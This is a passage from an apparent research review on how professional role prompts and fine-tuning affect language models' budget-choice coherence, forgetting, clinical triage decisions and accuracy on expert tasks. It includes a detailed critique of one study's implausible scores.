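Behaviour can also change long before the underlying ability does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught models an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but could still interpret them in context until training had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. The behaviour disappeared after a time proportional to 1/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step), while the ability decayed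 after a time proportional to 1/*η*². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make the behaviour last ten times as long and the ability a hundred times as long. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language showed a similar gap. If the pattern holds for professional training, a lightly fine-tuned specialist that handles budgets badly may still have the ability to handle them well.

Researchers disagree about which abilities fine-tuning damages most. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three explanations. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge, the damage should be similar whatever the new facts look like. If new facts compete with old ones for limited capacity, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of facts. If similar representations interfere with each other, it should be concentrated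 on material close to the new facts. The paper attributes the forgetting to interference, so economic training might do the most damage to tasks that resemble economics but were not part of the training, such as a budget experiment.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to words that the new data rarely contain. Each training step lowers the scores of words that were not the right answer, and the usual training algorithm rescales updates so that even weak ones can have an effect. Changing one setting of that algorithm for only the rare words prevented 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting. If this is right, how much ability a specialised agent loses on a task should depend on whether the outputs the task needs, such as prices and quantities, appeared often in the agent's new training data.

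The training method matters too. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of performance on the new task. They explain the difference by how far a model's answers move from those of the original, measured by the KL divergence

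Σ π₀(*y*) log[π₀(*y*)/π(*y*)]

where π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training. The value is 0 if nothing has changed. They averaged it over questions from the new task, and it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among their language models. A model that learns from its own answers tends to stay close to where it began, while one that copies other people's answers can end up far away.

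*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they can't yet explain why a larger divergence disrupts older knowledge. Still, two specialised agents that are equally good at their profession may have lost very different amounts of ability elsewhere, and a company could check the divergence without testing every old ability.

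Forgetting need not lower the CCEI, however. A model that has lost the ability to compare prices might start splitting every budget equally, which is perfectly coherent. Its score would fall only if its mistakes varied from round to round in ways that fit no single objective. Forgetting also can't have caused Wen's result, because a role prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

### When a role settles which norm applies

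*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A specialist character set up by a role prompt has probably been refined less, which is a reason to expect it to be less consistent.

But the Assistant's instructions are broad enough that it could sensibly spend its 100 points aiming for an even split, a safe outcome or the highest average payoff. If it changes its aim between rounds, its choices may conflict. Leibo and colleagues describe a decision as the answer to three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? A role prompt supplies the answer to the second question and may rule out some of these aims.

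This argument is strongest for the economist. Economists are supposed to list their options, work out the consequences and choose the one with the highest expected value, so the role should encourage coherent choices, but Wen reports the opposite. A biotechnology expert has no comparable rule for dividing points between A and B, so there is less reason to expect an improvement. Leibo and colleagues expect standards of reasoning to vary between disciplines, and if they are right, specialisation may have no single effect.

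Any benefit would be hard to detect in the standard budget tasks, where even GPT-3.5 was almost fully coherent. A better test would use tasks where the general model is less consistent, such as those with restated prices, and check whether giving it a relevant role makes it more consistent.

Fine-tuning might make an agent follow norms more consistently than prompting does. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state and follow deliberately, from implicit norms, which people absorb through repetition. They compare this absorption to fine-tuning. People still follow habitual norms well when distracted, but less familiar kinds of judgement suffer. If the comparison holds, a fine-tuned clinician agent should apply its norms more reliably than a prompted one when a case is long and complicated, though it may also have forgotten more of what it knew outside medicine.

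High risk could make a specialised agent more consistent or less. Professions often have their clearest rules for dangerous cases. For example, a clinician who suspects a stroke sends the patient to hospital. A role should help most in such cases, and models do appear more consistent when one norm clearly applies. In other dangerous cases, norms conflict, as when a treatment might save a patient or do serious harm. The role then gives the agent more considerations to balance but no fixed way to balance them.

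### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Role prompt | Fine-tuning | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional goals conflict with rationality (Wen) | Less coherent | Less coherent as specialisation deepens | Largest loss |
| The role sets a fixed priority | Different choices, equally coherent | Different choices, equally coherent | No loss if the priority stays the same |
| The role makes priorities shift | Less coherent, especially if the agent favours whatever costs more | Less coherent unless training makes the priority habitual | Contradictions mainly between low-risk and high-risk choices, if risk triggers the shift |
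| Training damages other abilities | No effect | Worse outside the domain; less coherent only if errors vary | No effect of risk itself |
| The role settles which norm applies | More coherent if the role fits the task | More coherent within the domain | More consistent under one clear norm, less if norms conflict |

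## Budget experiments with professional role prompts

Wen gave a model two professions in turn and reported that its choices became far less coherent. Wang and colleagues gave four other models a range of roles, including occupations, and found no significant change in coherence in any of 112 comparisons. Both experiments follow Chen and colleagues' design, so their results conflict directly. Wen's figures have problems that make them hard to trust, but Wang and colleagues left out some conditions in which a role might matter.

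### Wen's results

Wen built the agents with OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that lets a developer store instructions for a model and hold separate conversations with it. Each agent's "system introduction" set out its role and constraints. The economist, for example, was told to reason from utility maximisation, game theory and cost-benefit analysis. Software sent every agent the same budgets, prices and instructions, and each agent completed 100 sets of 25 rounds. Wen also added Chen and colleagues' experimental results for people and for GPT.

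| Decision maker | Sets × rounds | GARP violations | Mean CCEI | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 347 × 25 | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT | 100 × 25 | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 100 × 25 | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic agent (new) | 100 × 25 | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 100 × 25 | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 × 25 | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

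The fairest comparison is between the specialists and the basic agents, which should differ only in their roles. The basic agents averaged 0.916 and 0.850 on the CCEI, while the specialists averaged 0.298 and 0.127. Even restating the prices, which badly disrupted GPT-3.5's choices, had lowered its score by at most about 0.3.

The economist's result is the strangest, with the most GARP violations in the table. Wen's economist was supposed to maximise utility, and an agent that does so passes GARP. Wen suggests that it relied too heavily on theoretical assumptions and couldn't adapt to real-world noise. But the task consists only of two prices and a budget, with no such noise, and an agent that applied the theory rigidly would pass.

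### Problems with the comparison

The violation counts don't show the same gap as the CCEI. The biotechnology expert has 88 violations, compared with 99 for the basic agent and 70 for the new basic agent, neither of which has a profession. The two basic agents differ from each other by more than either differs from the biotechnology expert, and Wen doesn't explain what was new about the second one.

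In the abstract, Wen writes that GPT and the basic agents remained more stable and consistent than the specialists. A count of 99 is hard to reconcile with that. Wen also writes in the abstract that the specialists are prone to large fluctuations when risk is high, but later in the paper describes the basic agent that way.

It is unclear what the basic agent was. Wen describes it in one place as an assistant running on o1-mini, like the others, and in another as a model that uses only simple decision rules or heuristic algorithms. If the second description is right, the experiment has no general model as a baseline, so the gap in CCEI can't be attributed to specialisation.

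The GPT row can't serve as a baseline for the specialists because it comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model than o1-mini, so any difference could be due to the model. Wen's figures for this row also don't match those in the source, Chen and colleagues' experiment. In the standard version of that experiment, between 5 and 19 of every 100 sets violated GARP, depending on the task, and the mean CCEI was at least 0.997. Wen gives 3 violations and a mean of 0.873. The closest mean Chen and colleagues report is 0.871, from the social task with a list of 11 options. A third of the sets in that condition scored below 0.9, so far more than three of them must have violated GARP.

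The two GPT figures are also hard to reconcile. If 3 of the 100 sets violated GARP, the other 97 each had a CCEI of 1, so the mean must be at least 0.97 even if the three violating sets scored zero. The same minimum applies if the 3 refers to individual contradictions, because three contradictions can affect at most three sets. Both figures could be right if the column gave the average number of contradictions per set, but Wen doesn't describe it that way.

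The human row has a similar problem, because it doesn't match any condition in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Wen lists 347 people with 25 rounds each, but Chen and colleagues divided those people among three versions of the experiment, and each person made 100 decisions across four tasks.

Wen also wrongly describes the Spearman correlation as a measure of how closely an agent's decisions match those of humans. By that definition, the humans' score of −0.750 would mean that people strongly disagree with themselves. The score makes sense as Chen and colleagues' measure of how purchases respond to prices. The four human averages that Chen and colleagues report, from −0.673 to −0.826, have a mean of about −0.74.

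On this reading, the correlations provide some evidence that the roles had an effect. The biotechnology expert responded only weakly to prices, with a score of −0.175. The economist scored −0.369, fairly close to the first basic agent's −0.459. But a weak response to prices isn't necessarily incoherent. A laboratory that needs one bottle of buffer for every bottle of reagent will buy them in equal numbers at any price. Its ratio of purchases doesn't respond to relative prices, but its choices are coherent.

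Wen's claim about high risk has the least support. Prices varied widely in the high-risk rounds, but Wen reports only one CCEI per agent, covering both low-risk and high-risk rounds. The table therefore doesn't show whether the specialists did worse when risk was high, or whether the basic agents did too.

Wen acknowledges several limitations, including the use of only two professions and the simplicity of the tasks, but not the problems described above. The paper also reports no significance tests and no measure of how much scores varied between sets.

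### Scores far below random choice

Wen's specialists had CCEIs far below 0.72, which is roughly what random choice scores in Chen and colleagues' design. An agent that merely lost track of its goals or became careless should drift towards the random score, so ordinary carelessness is not enough to explain the result.

A score that low requires large and opposite mistakes. Suppose A costs 4 points per unit and B costs 1, and an agent spends all 100 points on A, buying 25 units. In another round the prices are reversed, and the agent spends everything on B, again buying 25 units. Each bundle would have cost only 25 points in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.25. Because the CCEI depends on the worst contradiction, these two rounds would keep the score at 0.25 even if the choices in the other 23 were perfectly consistent.

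The economist's mean of 0.298 could therefore reflect real behaviour. An agent told to maximise returns might well put all its points on one product each time, which makes any mistake as large as possible. If it sometimes mistook a high price for a high return, it would spend everything on the more expensive product. A few such rounds in each set could produce a score near 0.3 and still leave a mildly negative correlation with prices. Misreading the task in this way might have little to do with economics as a specialism.

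The biotechnology expert's 0.127 is much harder to explain. Wen describes the budget task as consistent with Chen and colleagues', but doesn't list the prices. In their experiment, a unit of a product cost between 1 and 10 points. No price could fall by more than nine-tenths between rounds, so a bundle that cost 100 points in one round cost at least 10 in any other. Below *e* = 0.1, no comparison between bundles counts, so no contradiction is possible. With these prices, an agent that spends its whole budget can't have a CCEI below 0.1, whatever it buys.

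An average of 0.127 is close to that floor. To score that low, the agent would have needed two rounds with nearly the most extreme prices possible, in opposite directions, and would have had to spend almost everything on the wrong product in both. Prices were drawn at random, so most sets of 25 rounds wouldn't contain such a pair.

If the violation column counts sets, the result is impossible with those prices. Twelve of the expert's 100 sets would have passed GARP and scored 1, contributing 12 points to a total of 12.7. The other 88 would total 0.7, an average of about 0.008. Wen may have used a much wider range of prices, but a score of 0.008 in the example above would require one product to cost about 125 times as much as the other.

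A fault in the scoring is a more natural explanation. The program may have recorded a zero for many failed sets or unusable answers. Wen doesn't say how the analysis treated invalid answers or unspent points. Recording a zero for every failed set wouldn't explain the economist's row, though, because its mean was 0.298 even though every set apparently failed.

Confusion about units is another possibility. Wen writes that the agents had to choose "the quantity to purchase or the allocation ratio", and these are different numbers. When A costs 4 points and B costs 1, an agent that always wants equal amounts of each spends 80 points on A and 20 on B, which buys 20 units of each. When the prices are reversed, it spends 20 on A and 80 on B. These choices are fully coherent, but if a program treated the points as units, it would record bundles of (80, 20) and (20, 80). These bundles would appear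 to cost 340 and 160 at the first round's prices, and 160 and 340 at the second's, so the CCEI would be 160/340, or about 0.47. If one product were ten times as expensive as the other, the CCEI would be about 0.2.

This mistake can't have affected most of the specialists' rounds, because it would also have made their correlations with prices positive. But a small processing error like this can easily make a sensible buyer look worse than a random one. Without the prices and the agents' raw answers, nobody can tell how much of Wen's result is due to the agents and how much to the scoring.

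### Fourteen roles in four models

Wang and colleagues ran a much more careful test, reusing the earlier experiment's risk task (a split between two assets) and social task (a split with a stranger). Two of the team, Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, were also among Chen's co-authors.

The experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, the large open model DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The standard prompt told each model to act as "a human decision maker", explained how one round would determine its hypothetical payment, and gave a worked example. The model answered one round at a time and could still see its earlier answers. Each model completed 100 sets of 25 rounds for each task and condition.

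The researchers then replaced "a human decision maker" with one of 14 roles. Eight were demographic, such as an elderly person or someone with an elementary school education. The other six were occupations, each with a job description. The mathematician's prompt, for example, listed core tasks such as addressing "the relationships of quantities" and supplementary tasks such as designing and deciphering encryption systems.

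Four models, two tasks and 14 roles give 112 comparisons with the standard prompt. With that many tests, about five or six would appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, so the researchers corrected for multiple testing. None of the 112 differences in mean CCEI was close to significant.

A result like this is informative only if the experiment could have detected a real effect. Wang and colleagues ran 100 sets per condition, having calculated in advance that detecting a difference of 0.01 would take 24 in the risk task and 18 in the social task. The calculation assumed that scores would vary as much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and it may underestimate the number needed for the smaller models. But the drop Wen reports is more than 50 times as large as 0.01, and an effect of even a tenth of that size would have been hard to miss.

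Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 0.994 and 1, so a suitable role could hardly have raised their scores. There was still plenty of room for a harmful role to lower them, which is the effect Wen claims. Llama's average of 0.953 in the risk task left room for change in both directions, but no role changed it significantly.

### Occupations and preferences

None of the occupations is close to a biotechnology expert. Wang and colleagues name only the mathematician, but they took their occupations from an earlier experiment, *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used seven: mathematician, public relations specialist, journalist, investment fund manager, game theorist, teacher and legislator. Mei, Xie and colleagues chose these because OpenAI researchers had identified them as highly exposed to language models. The game theorist and the fund manager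 are the nearest to Wen's economist. If Wang and colleagues' six occupations all come from this list, they include at least one of those two.

The roles might have left the CCEI unchanged because the models ignored them, as GPT-3.5 may have done with Chen and colleagues' demographic prompts. Wang and colleagues' second experiment helps check this, because the same four models played economic games under the same 14 roles.

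The games produced five decisions for each model:

- In the dictator game, the model divides $100 between itself and another player, who has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $100 and the other accepts it or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The model plays each side separately, and as the responder it states the lowest offer it would accept.
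- In the public goods game, four players each have $20 and decide how much to put into a shared project. Every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of the four.
- In the bomb risk game, the model chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. It earns a dollar per box, but gets nothing if one of them contains the bomb.

In the bomb game, opening *k* boxes pays *k* dollars with a probability of (100 − *k*)/100. The expected payment is *k*(100 − *k*)/100, which reaches its maximum of $25 at 50 boxes. Opening fewer boxes lowers the expected payment but raises the chance of earning something, so the number of boxes opened is a simple measure of caution.

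The roles changed these decisions significantly in 100 of 280 comparisons (35.7 per cent). Occupations did so more often (48.3 per cent) than demographic descriptions (26.3 per cent). The effect also depended on the game. Roles changed the lowest acceptable offer in 51.8 per cent of comparisons, but contributions to the public project in only 12.5 per cent.

So the models responded to their roles, including the demographic ones that had no effect on GPT-3.5. The difference in prompts may have contributed, since the games began from "You are a helpful assistant" and the budget tasks from "a human decision maker". Still, roles that can change a model's preferences in a game did not make its budget choices less coherent.

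Role prompts can change an agent's preferences without making them contradictory. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play the responder in the ultimatum game. In most sessions, it would accept as little as $1 as a mathematician but demanded $50, half the total, as a legislator. Accepting any positive offer earns the most money in a single game, while insisting on half enforces an equal split. An agent could follow either rule consistently, so switching roles would change the decisions a company gets without making them erratic.

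This result supports the argument that a role can set a fixed priority, and it fits poorly with Wen's view that professional goals and economic rationality inherently conflict. An occupation that changes nearly half of a model's game decisions has given the model somewhat different goals, so if Wen were right, the model should have become somewhat less coherent.

### Questions asked together and lists of options

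Wang and colleagues also varied the format of the budget tasks while keeping the standard role. In one condition, they put all 25 rounds into a single prompt and asked for 25 answers at once. In another, they replaced the free division of points with a list of 21 options, in steps of 5 points. The table gives the mean CCEI.

| Model and task | One round at a time | All 25 rounds at once | 21 options |
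|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The format had almost no effect on the two large models but a large effect on the small ones. Asking all the questions at once lowered Qwen's score in the risk task by 0.241, to little better than random choice, and Llama's in the social task by 0.212. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less opportunity to reason through the rounds in sequence.

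These results make the finding on roles more convincing because they show that the CCEI could fall in this experiment. The same small models that lost up to 0.24 when the format changed showed no significant loss under any of the 14 roles. The results also suggest that some of this sensitivity to format disappears in more capable models, since GPT-3.5's coherence had dropped when it chose from a list but GPT-4o's did not.

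A company testing a specialised agent could easily mistake an effect of question format for an effect of the role. Suppose it tests a general model one question at a time, then gives its new "economist" a spreadsheet of 25 purchases. If the model is small, the economist may look much less coherent even though the role had no effect. Wen sent the same instructions to every agent, so a difference in format alone can't explain the gap between the specialists and the basic agents.

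The list of options also affected preferences. It significantly changed 55 per cent of the models' decisions in the games, including some by the large models whose CCEI had stayed the same. Here too, preferences could change without a change in coherence, so a high CCEI didn't guarantee that a model would make the same decision in a new format.

### Could both results be right?

Wang and colleagues' experiment is far stronger than Wen's, but it isn't a replication. Wen used o1-mini, a reasoning model, while none of Wang and colleagues' four models is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are. It would be odd if such training made a model more vulnerable to a role prompt in a task this simple, but their experiment can't rule that out.

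Their tasks also left less room for the role to affect the model's choices. They told their models that the points would become money and who would receive it. In the risk task, they also told the model to maximise its payoff. In the social task, they asked only for the decisions that the model would "like most", and the roles still had no significant effect on coherence. In contrast, Wen's products were identified only as A and B, so a model in the biotechnology expert role might have imagined a different use for them in each round.

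The roles differed too. A list of a mathematician's duties doesn't specify which goal should come first when goals conflict, whereas the role of Wen's biotechnology expert explicitly emphasised safety, ethics and research priorities. If a role causes problems by giving an agent several priorities without a fixed way to balance them, Wang and colleagues' job descriptions may not have tested this properly.

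The most important difference may be memory. Wang and colleagues kept each model's earlier answers in view, so a model that had spent 60 points on the cheaper asset in round 1 could see this and do something similar in round 2. Its coherence might come partly from copying itself. Wen started each "round of experiments" in a new thread so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the agent, but this could mean a new thread for every purchase or for every set of 25. If it was for every purchase, the specialists had to interpret their roles afresh each time. Otherwise, the two experiments were alike in this respect.

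An agent with a stable objective will satisfy GARP even if it forgets each purchase immediately. An agent without one may need to see its earlier answers to stay consistent, and in practice it often won't have them. For example, a laboratory's purchasing agent might handle orders in March and June in separate conversations. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that prompts assigning common occupations don't disturb a model's budget choices within one conversation, but much weaker evidence about purchases made in separate ones.

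Repeating Wen's experiment could settle most of this at little cost. Researchers would give the same model the basic, economist and biotechnology roles, run each role with and without the model's earlier answers in view, and score rounds with narrow and wide price gaps separately. They would also score random choosers on the same budgets and publish the prices and raw answers. If the biotechnology expert still scored far below random choice after someone checked its purchases by hand, Wen's claim would have much better support.

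## Role prompts in clinical and other expert tasks

Budget experiments measure coherence but not accuracy, because no single purchase is right or wrong. Professional tasks usually have a correct answer, or at least one that experts prefer, and researchers who test role prompts on them mostly measure accuracy or quality. A role can change these scores considerably, sometimes by 20 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether a role makes a model less consistent, because few of these experiments repeat a question or test whether one objective could explain all the answers.

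### Emergency roles in clinical triage

The clearest effect comes from the triage experiment in *The Persona Paradox*, which used 1,466 suspected strokes and 201 routine cases. Abdullahi and colleagues tested five models already trained for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, from 7 to 72 billion weights, and MedGemma-27B. They tested each model as an emergency physician, as an emergency nurse, as a "helpful assistant" and with no role. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a role to an already specialised model, and it has no general model as a baseline.

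The two emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by about 20 points and lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. Abdullahi and colleagues write that these effects cancel out and leave a modest net gain, but the size of the gain depends on the mix of patients. It is about 5 points if the two groups are weighted equally, and about 16 if every case is weighted equally, because there were seven times as many emergencies as routine cases. At these rates, the roles would lower overall accuracy in any service where fewer than a third of patients are emergencies, which surely includes most family practices.

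Perhaps the role makes the model more likely to answer "emergency", whatever the patient's condition. That would improve accuracy on suspected strokes and reduce it on routine cases, without any change in medical skill. The reported figures fit this explanation well. If emergency care was the right answer for every suspected stroke, a gain of 20 points means about 293 more "emergency" answers, and a loss of 10 points on routine cases could add another 20. Together, these would raise the share of "emergency" answers by 19 points across all 1,667 cases. The largest increase that Abdullahi and colleagues report under a medical role is 21 points, in the smallest HuatuoGPT model.

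Their other measures don't rule this explanation out. Medical roles raised the ratio of patients sent to care that was too urgent to patients sent to care that was not urgent enough. But this ratio rises whenever a model misses fewer emergencies, even if it sends no more routine patients to hospital. The roles also improved calibration on emergencies by about 20 points, meaning the probability a model gave its answer came closer to how often it was right. This may be the same effect counted twice, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises and its confidence doesn't.

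### Separating medical judgement from the threshold for action

A better test would separate the model's estimate of the risk from its risk attitude, which here is the probability of an emergency at which it acts. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this for triage, though without comparing roles. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and asked for its recommendation in a separate conversation. A decision maker who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should send a patient to emergency care when this probability exceeds

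cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral are equally bad, the threshold for referral is 50 per cent. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of needing emergency care would be referred under the second threshold but not the first, although the medical assessment is the same.

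Models with similar medical judgement can behave very differently if they use different thresholds for recommending emergency care. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended it for only 48 per cent of true emergencies and about 10 per cent of other cases. The other models that Yamin and colleagues tested, including Claude Fable 5, caught 94 to 100 per cent of emergencies and wrongly referred 12 to 28 per cent of other cases. Yet all the models, including the one that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking patients by risk. In a random pair of one emergency and one non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95 per cent of the time. The threshold can account for differences much larger than 20 points, although it didn't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than its underlying model's probabilities implied.

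Running this procedure with and without an emergency role would show whether the role changes the model's probability estimates or only its threshold for referral. If the role only lowered the threshold, it would be the kind of fixed priority that leaves choices coherent. A model that refers every patient with an estimated probability above 9 per cent is as coherent as one that refers every patient above 50 per cent, although their accuracy differs sharply between a stroke unit and a family practice.

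Abdullahi and colleagues also tried to control risk-taking directly by prompting models to act as a "bold" or "cautious" emergency physician. The largest HuatuoGPT model chose emergency care in 72 per cent of cases when cautious and 69 per cent when bold. With MedGemma the order reversed, at 85 per cent for cautious and 87 per cent for bold. These differences are small, and the words are ambiguous. Either physician might send more patients to hospital, the cautious one to avoid missing a stroke and the bold one because they act quickly on a suspicion.

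Stating how bad each error is removes this ambiguity. Yamin and colleagues told models in ordinary language how many times worse one error was than the other, and the more capable models generally changed their recommendations in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely. The Claude models changed their recommendations less than the ratio implied, and some small models hardly changed theirs when they answered without reasoning first. These were different models from those in *The Persona Paradox*, so the comparison isn't exact, but a hospital that cares about missed strokes has good reason to say so in the prompt rather than rely on an adjective.

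### What the "consistency rate" measures

*The Persona Paradox* also reports a consistency rate, and its results could be mistaken for evidence about Wen's claim. An emergency role raised the rate on emergencies by about 4 points in the largest HuatuoGPT model and had mixed or neutral effects in the others. On routine cases, the role lowered the rate by about 20 points in some smaller models.

Abdullahi and colleagues define the rate only as how often a model's written answer matches the one it internally ranked highest. A mismatch isn't always a fault. The HuatuoGPT models write out their reasoning, so some may have moved from their initial answer to a better one.

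The measure also treats each case separately. A model could recommend hospital for one patient and home care for a sicker one, and still score 100 per cent if its internal ranking agreed with its written answer both times. The rate does not measure repeatability either, because each model answered each case once, with the randomness of its output set to zero.

A model's decisions are coherent if one set of priorities explains them all. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this for diagnosis. They asked models for the probability of an illness and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained each model's decisions, and counted how many decisions those penalties predicted correctly. This is the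 nearest medical equivalent of a GARP test. The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were substantially but imperfectly coherent. They were much worse at describing their own priorities, so what a clinical agent reports about its priorities is a poor substitute for examining its decisions. The experiment didn't compare roles, and nobody seems to have run this test on the same model with and without a professional role.

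### Expert roles and accuracy

Outside medicine, telling a model that it is an expert usually makes little difference to whether it answers correctly. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, logic and subjects such as law and biology. The roles ranged from broad ("expert in history") to very narrow ("expert in Minoan civilization"), and another model chose the narrow ones to suit each question. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, accuracy improved or showed no significant change in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Gemma-2-27B did worst as a narrow expert, with significant losses in 22 per cent of tasks and gains in 11 per cent. Across all the models, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each step towards a narrower specialism and by 0.2 with each step towards a closer match between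 the expert's field and the question.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found larger losses. They tested six models with 12 roles, eight of them experts in a particular kind of task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a role to 68.0 per cent with the shortest role description and 66.3 per cent with the longest. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores open-ended answers out of ten, long expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories: writing, role-play, information extraction (by 0.65), science and technology (0.60) and reasoning (0.40). Scores fell for coding (by 0.65), the humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

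Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models are trained. They argue that a model learns facts in its first and longest stage of training, and learns tone, format and how to follow instructions later. On this account, a role prompt strengthens the later habits and interferes with recalling facts. This fits the MMLU result and the finding that a "safety monitor" role raised refusals of harmful requests on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. It fits the science results less well, because the judge gave higher marks to science answers even though accuracy on MMLU fell in all four groups of subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that the science role produced a structure the judge preferred without adding facts, in which case the higher marks would be weak evidence of expertise.

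The two experiments are hard to reconcile on factual questions. Most of the tasks in *Principled Personas* had between 400 and 1,300 questions, so a loss of three or four points in a single task could easily have fallen short of significance. But when the paper pooled all its tasks, broad expert roles had a small positive effect that was not significant, and narrower ones produced significant gains. Prompt length may explain part of the difference. *Principled Personas* used a single phrase, while Hu and colleagues wrote fuller descriptions and found that longer ones lowered MMLU scores more. Even their shortest version lowered scores by 3.6 points, though, so the choice of models and tests probably matters too.

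Sometimes almost any role helps, which suggests that the profession isn't the cause. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Every role raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, even when it was irrelevant to the question. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports something similar for questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 8.1 to 12.8 points under each of the ten roles, and the professor role helped most. For frontier models, the differences were at most 0.8 points. In both studies, much of the gain may come from the extra text in the prompt. An experiment that compares an expert role only with no role can't separate the effect of extra text from that of expertise, so it should also include an irrelevant role of the same length.

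### Depth and clarity in open-ended answers

When a question has no single correct answer, an expert role changes the style of the reply more than its overall quality. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 professions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a role, as a general expert in the field, and in the most suitable of 38 roles as picked by each of two software selection methods. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 with the conditions hidden. The table compares answers without a role with those from the better selection method.

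| Quality | No role | Selected expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 |
| Average of all six scores | 4.390 | 4.382 |

The average, which also includes relevance and how current the information was, hardly changed because the answers became deeper but less clear. Whether the role helped depended on the kind of question. For requests for advice, for example about chest pain, the selected role scored 4.403 and no role scored 4.376. For requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the role scored 4.319 and no role scored 4.435. The role's disadvantage on explanations was about four times as large as its tiny advantage on advice.

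All these scores are one model's ratings of a small model's answers, and AI judges may favour long, professional-sounding replies. *The Persona Paradox* gives some reason to be careful. Abdullahi and colleagues showed three clinicians pairs of answers to patients' questions, one written under a medical role and one without. A panel of AI judges had unanimously preferred the medical-role answer in half of the pairs and had preferred the other answer in the rest. When the clinicians were at least 50 per cent confident, they chose the medical-role answer 77.5 per cent of the time. They must have disagreed with the AI judges fairly often, unless most of these confident judgements were on pairs where the judges had preferred that answer. The clinicians also co-wrote the paper, although they didn't know which role had produced which answer.

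### Details that should not matter

The result in *Principled Personas* that bears most directly on consistency concerns irrelevant personal details rather than expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. "Your favorite color is green" has no bearing on an algebra problem, so a consistent model should do equally well with or without it. In the worst cases, such details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points.

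For each task, they compared the model's accuracy without any details with its accuracy under the most damaging name or colour. The difference was significant in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. Picking the worst of twelve names makes a significant loss more likely by chance, so the upper figure probably overstates how often names matter. But chance can't explain a drop of nearly 30 points on a task with hundreds of questions.

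This is inconsistency under harmless rewording, the hardest kind to defend in any profession. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes. They also tried having the models answer without a role, then revise the answer in character. Both methods helped the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but made the others worse overall.

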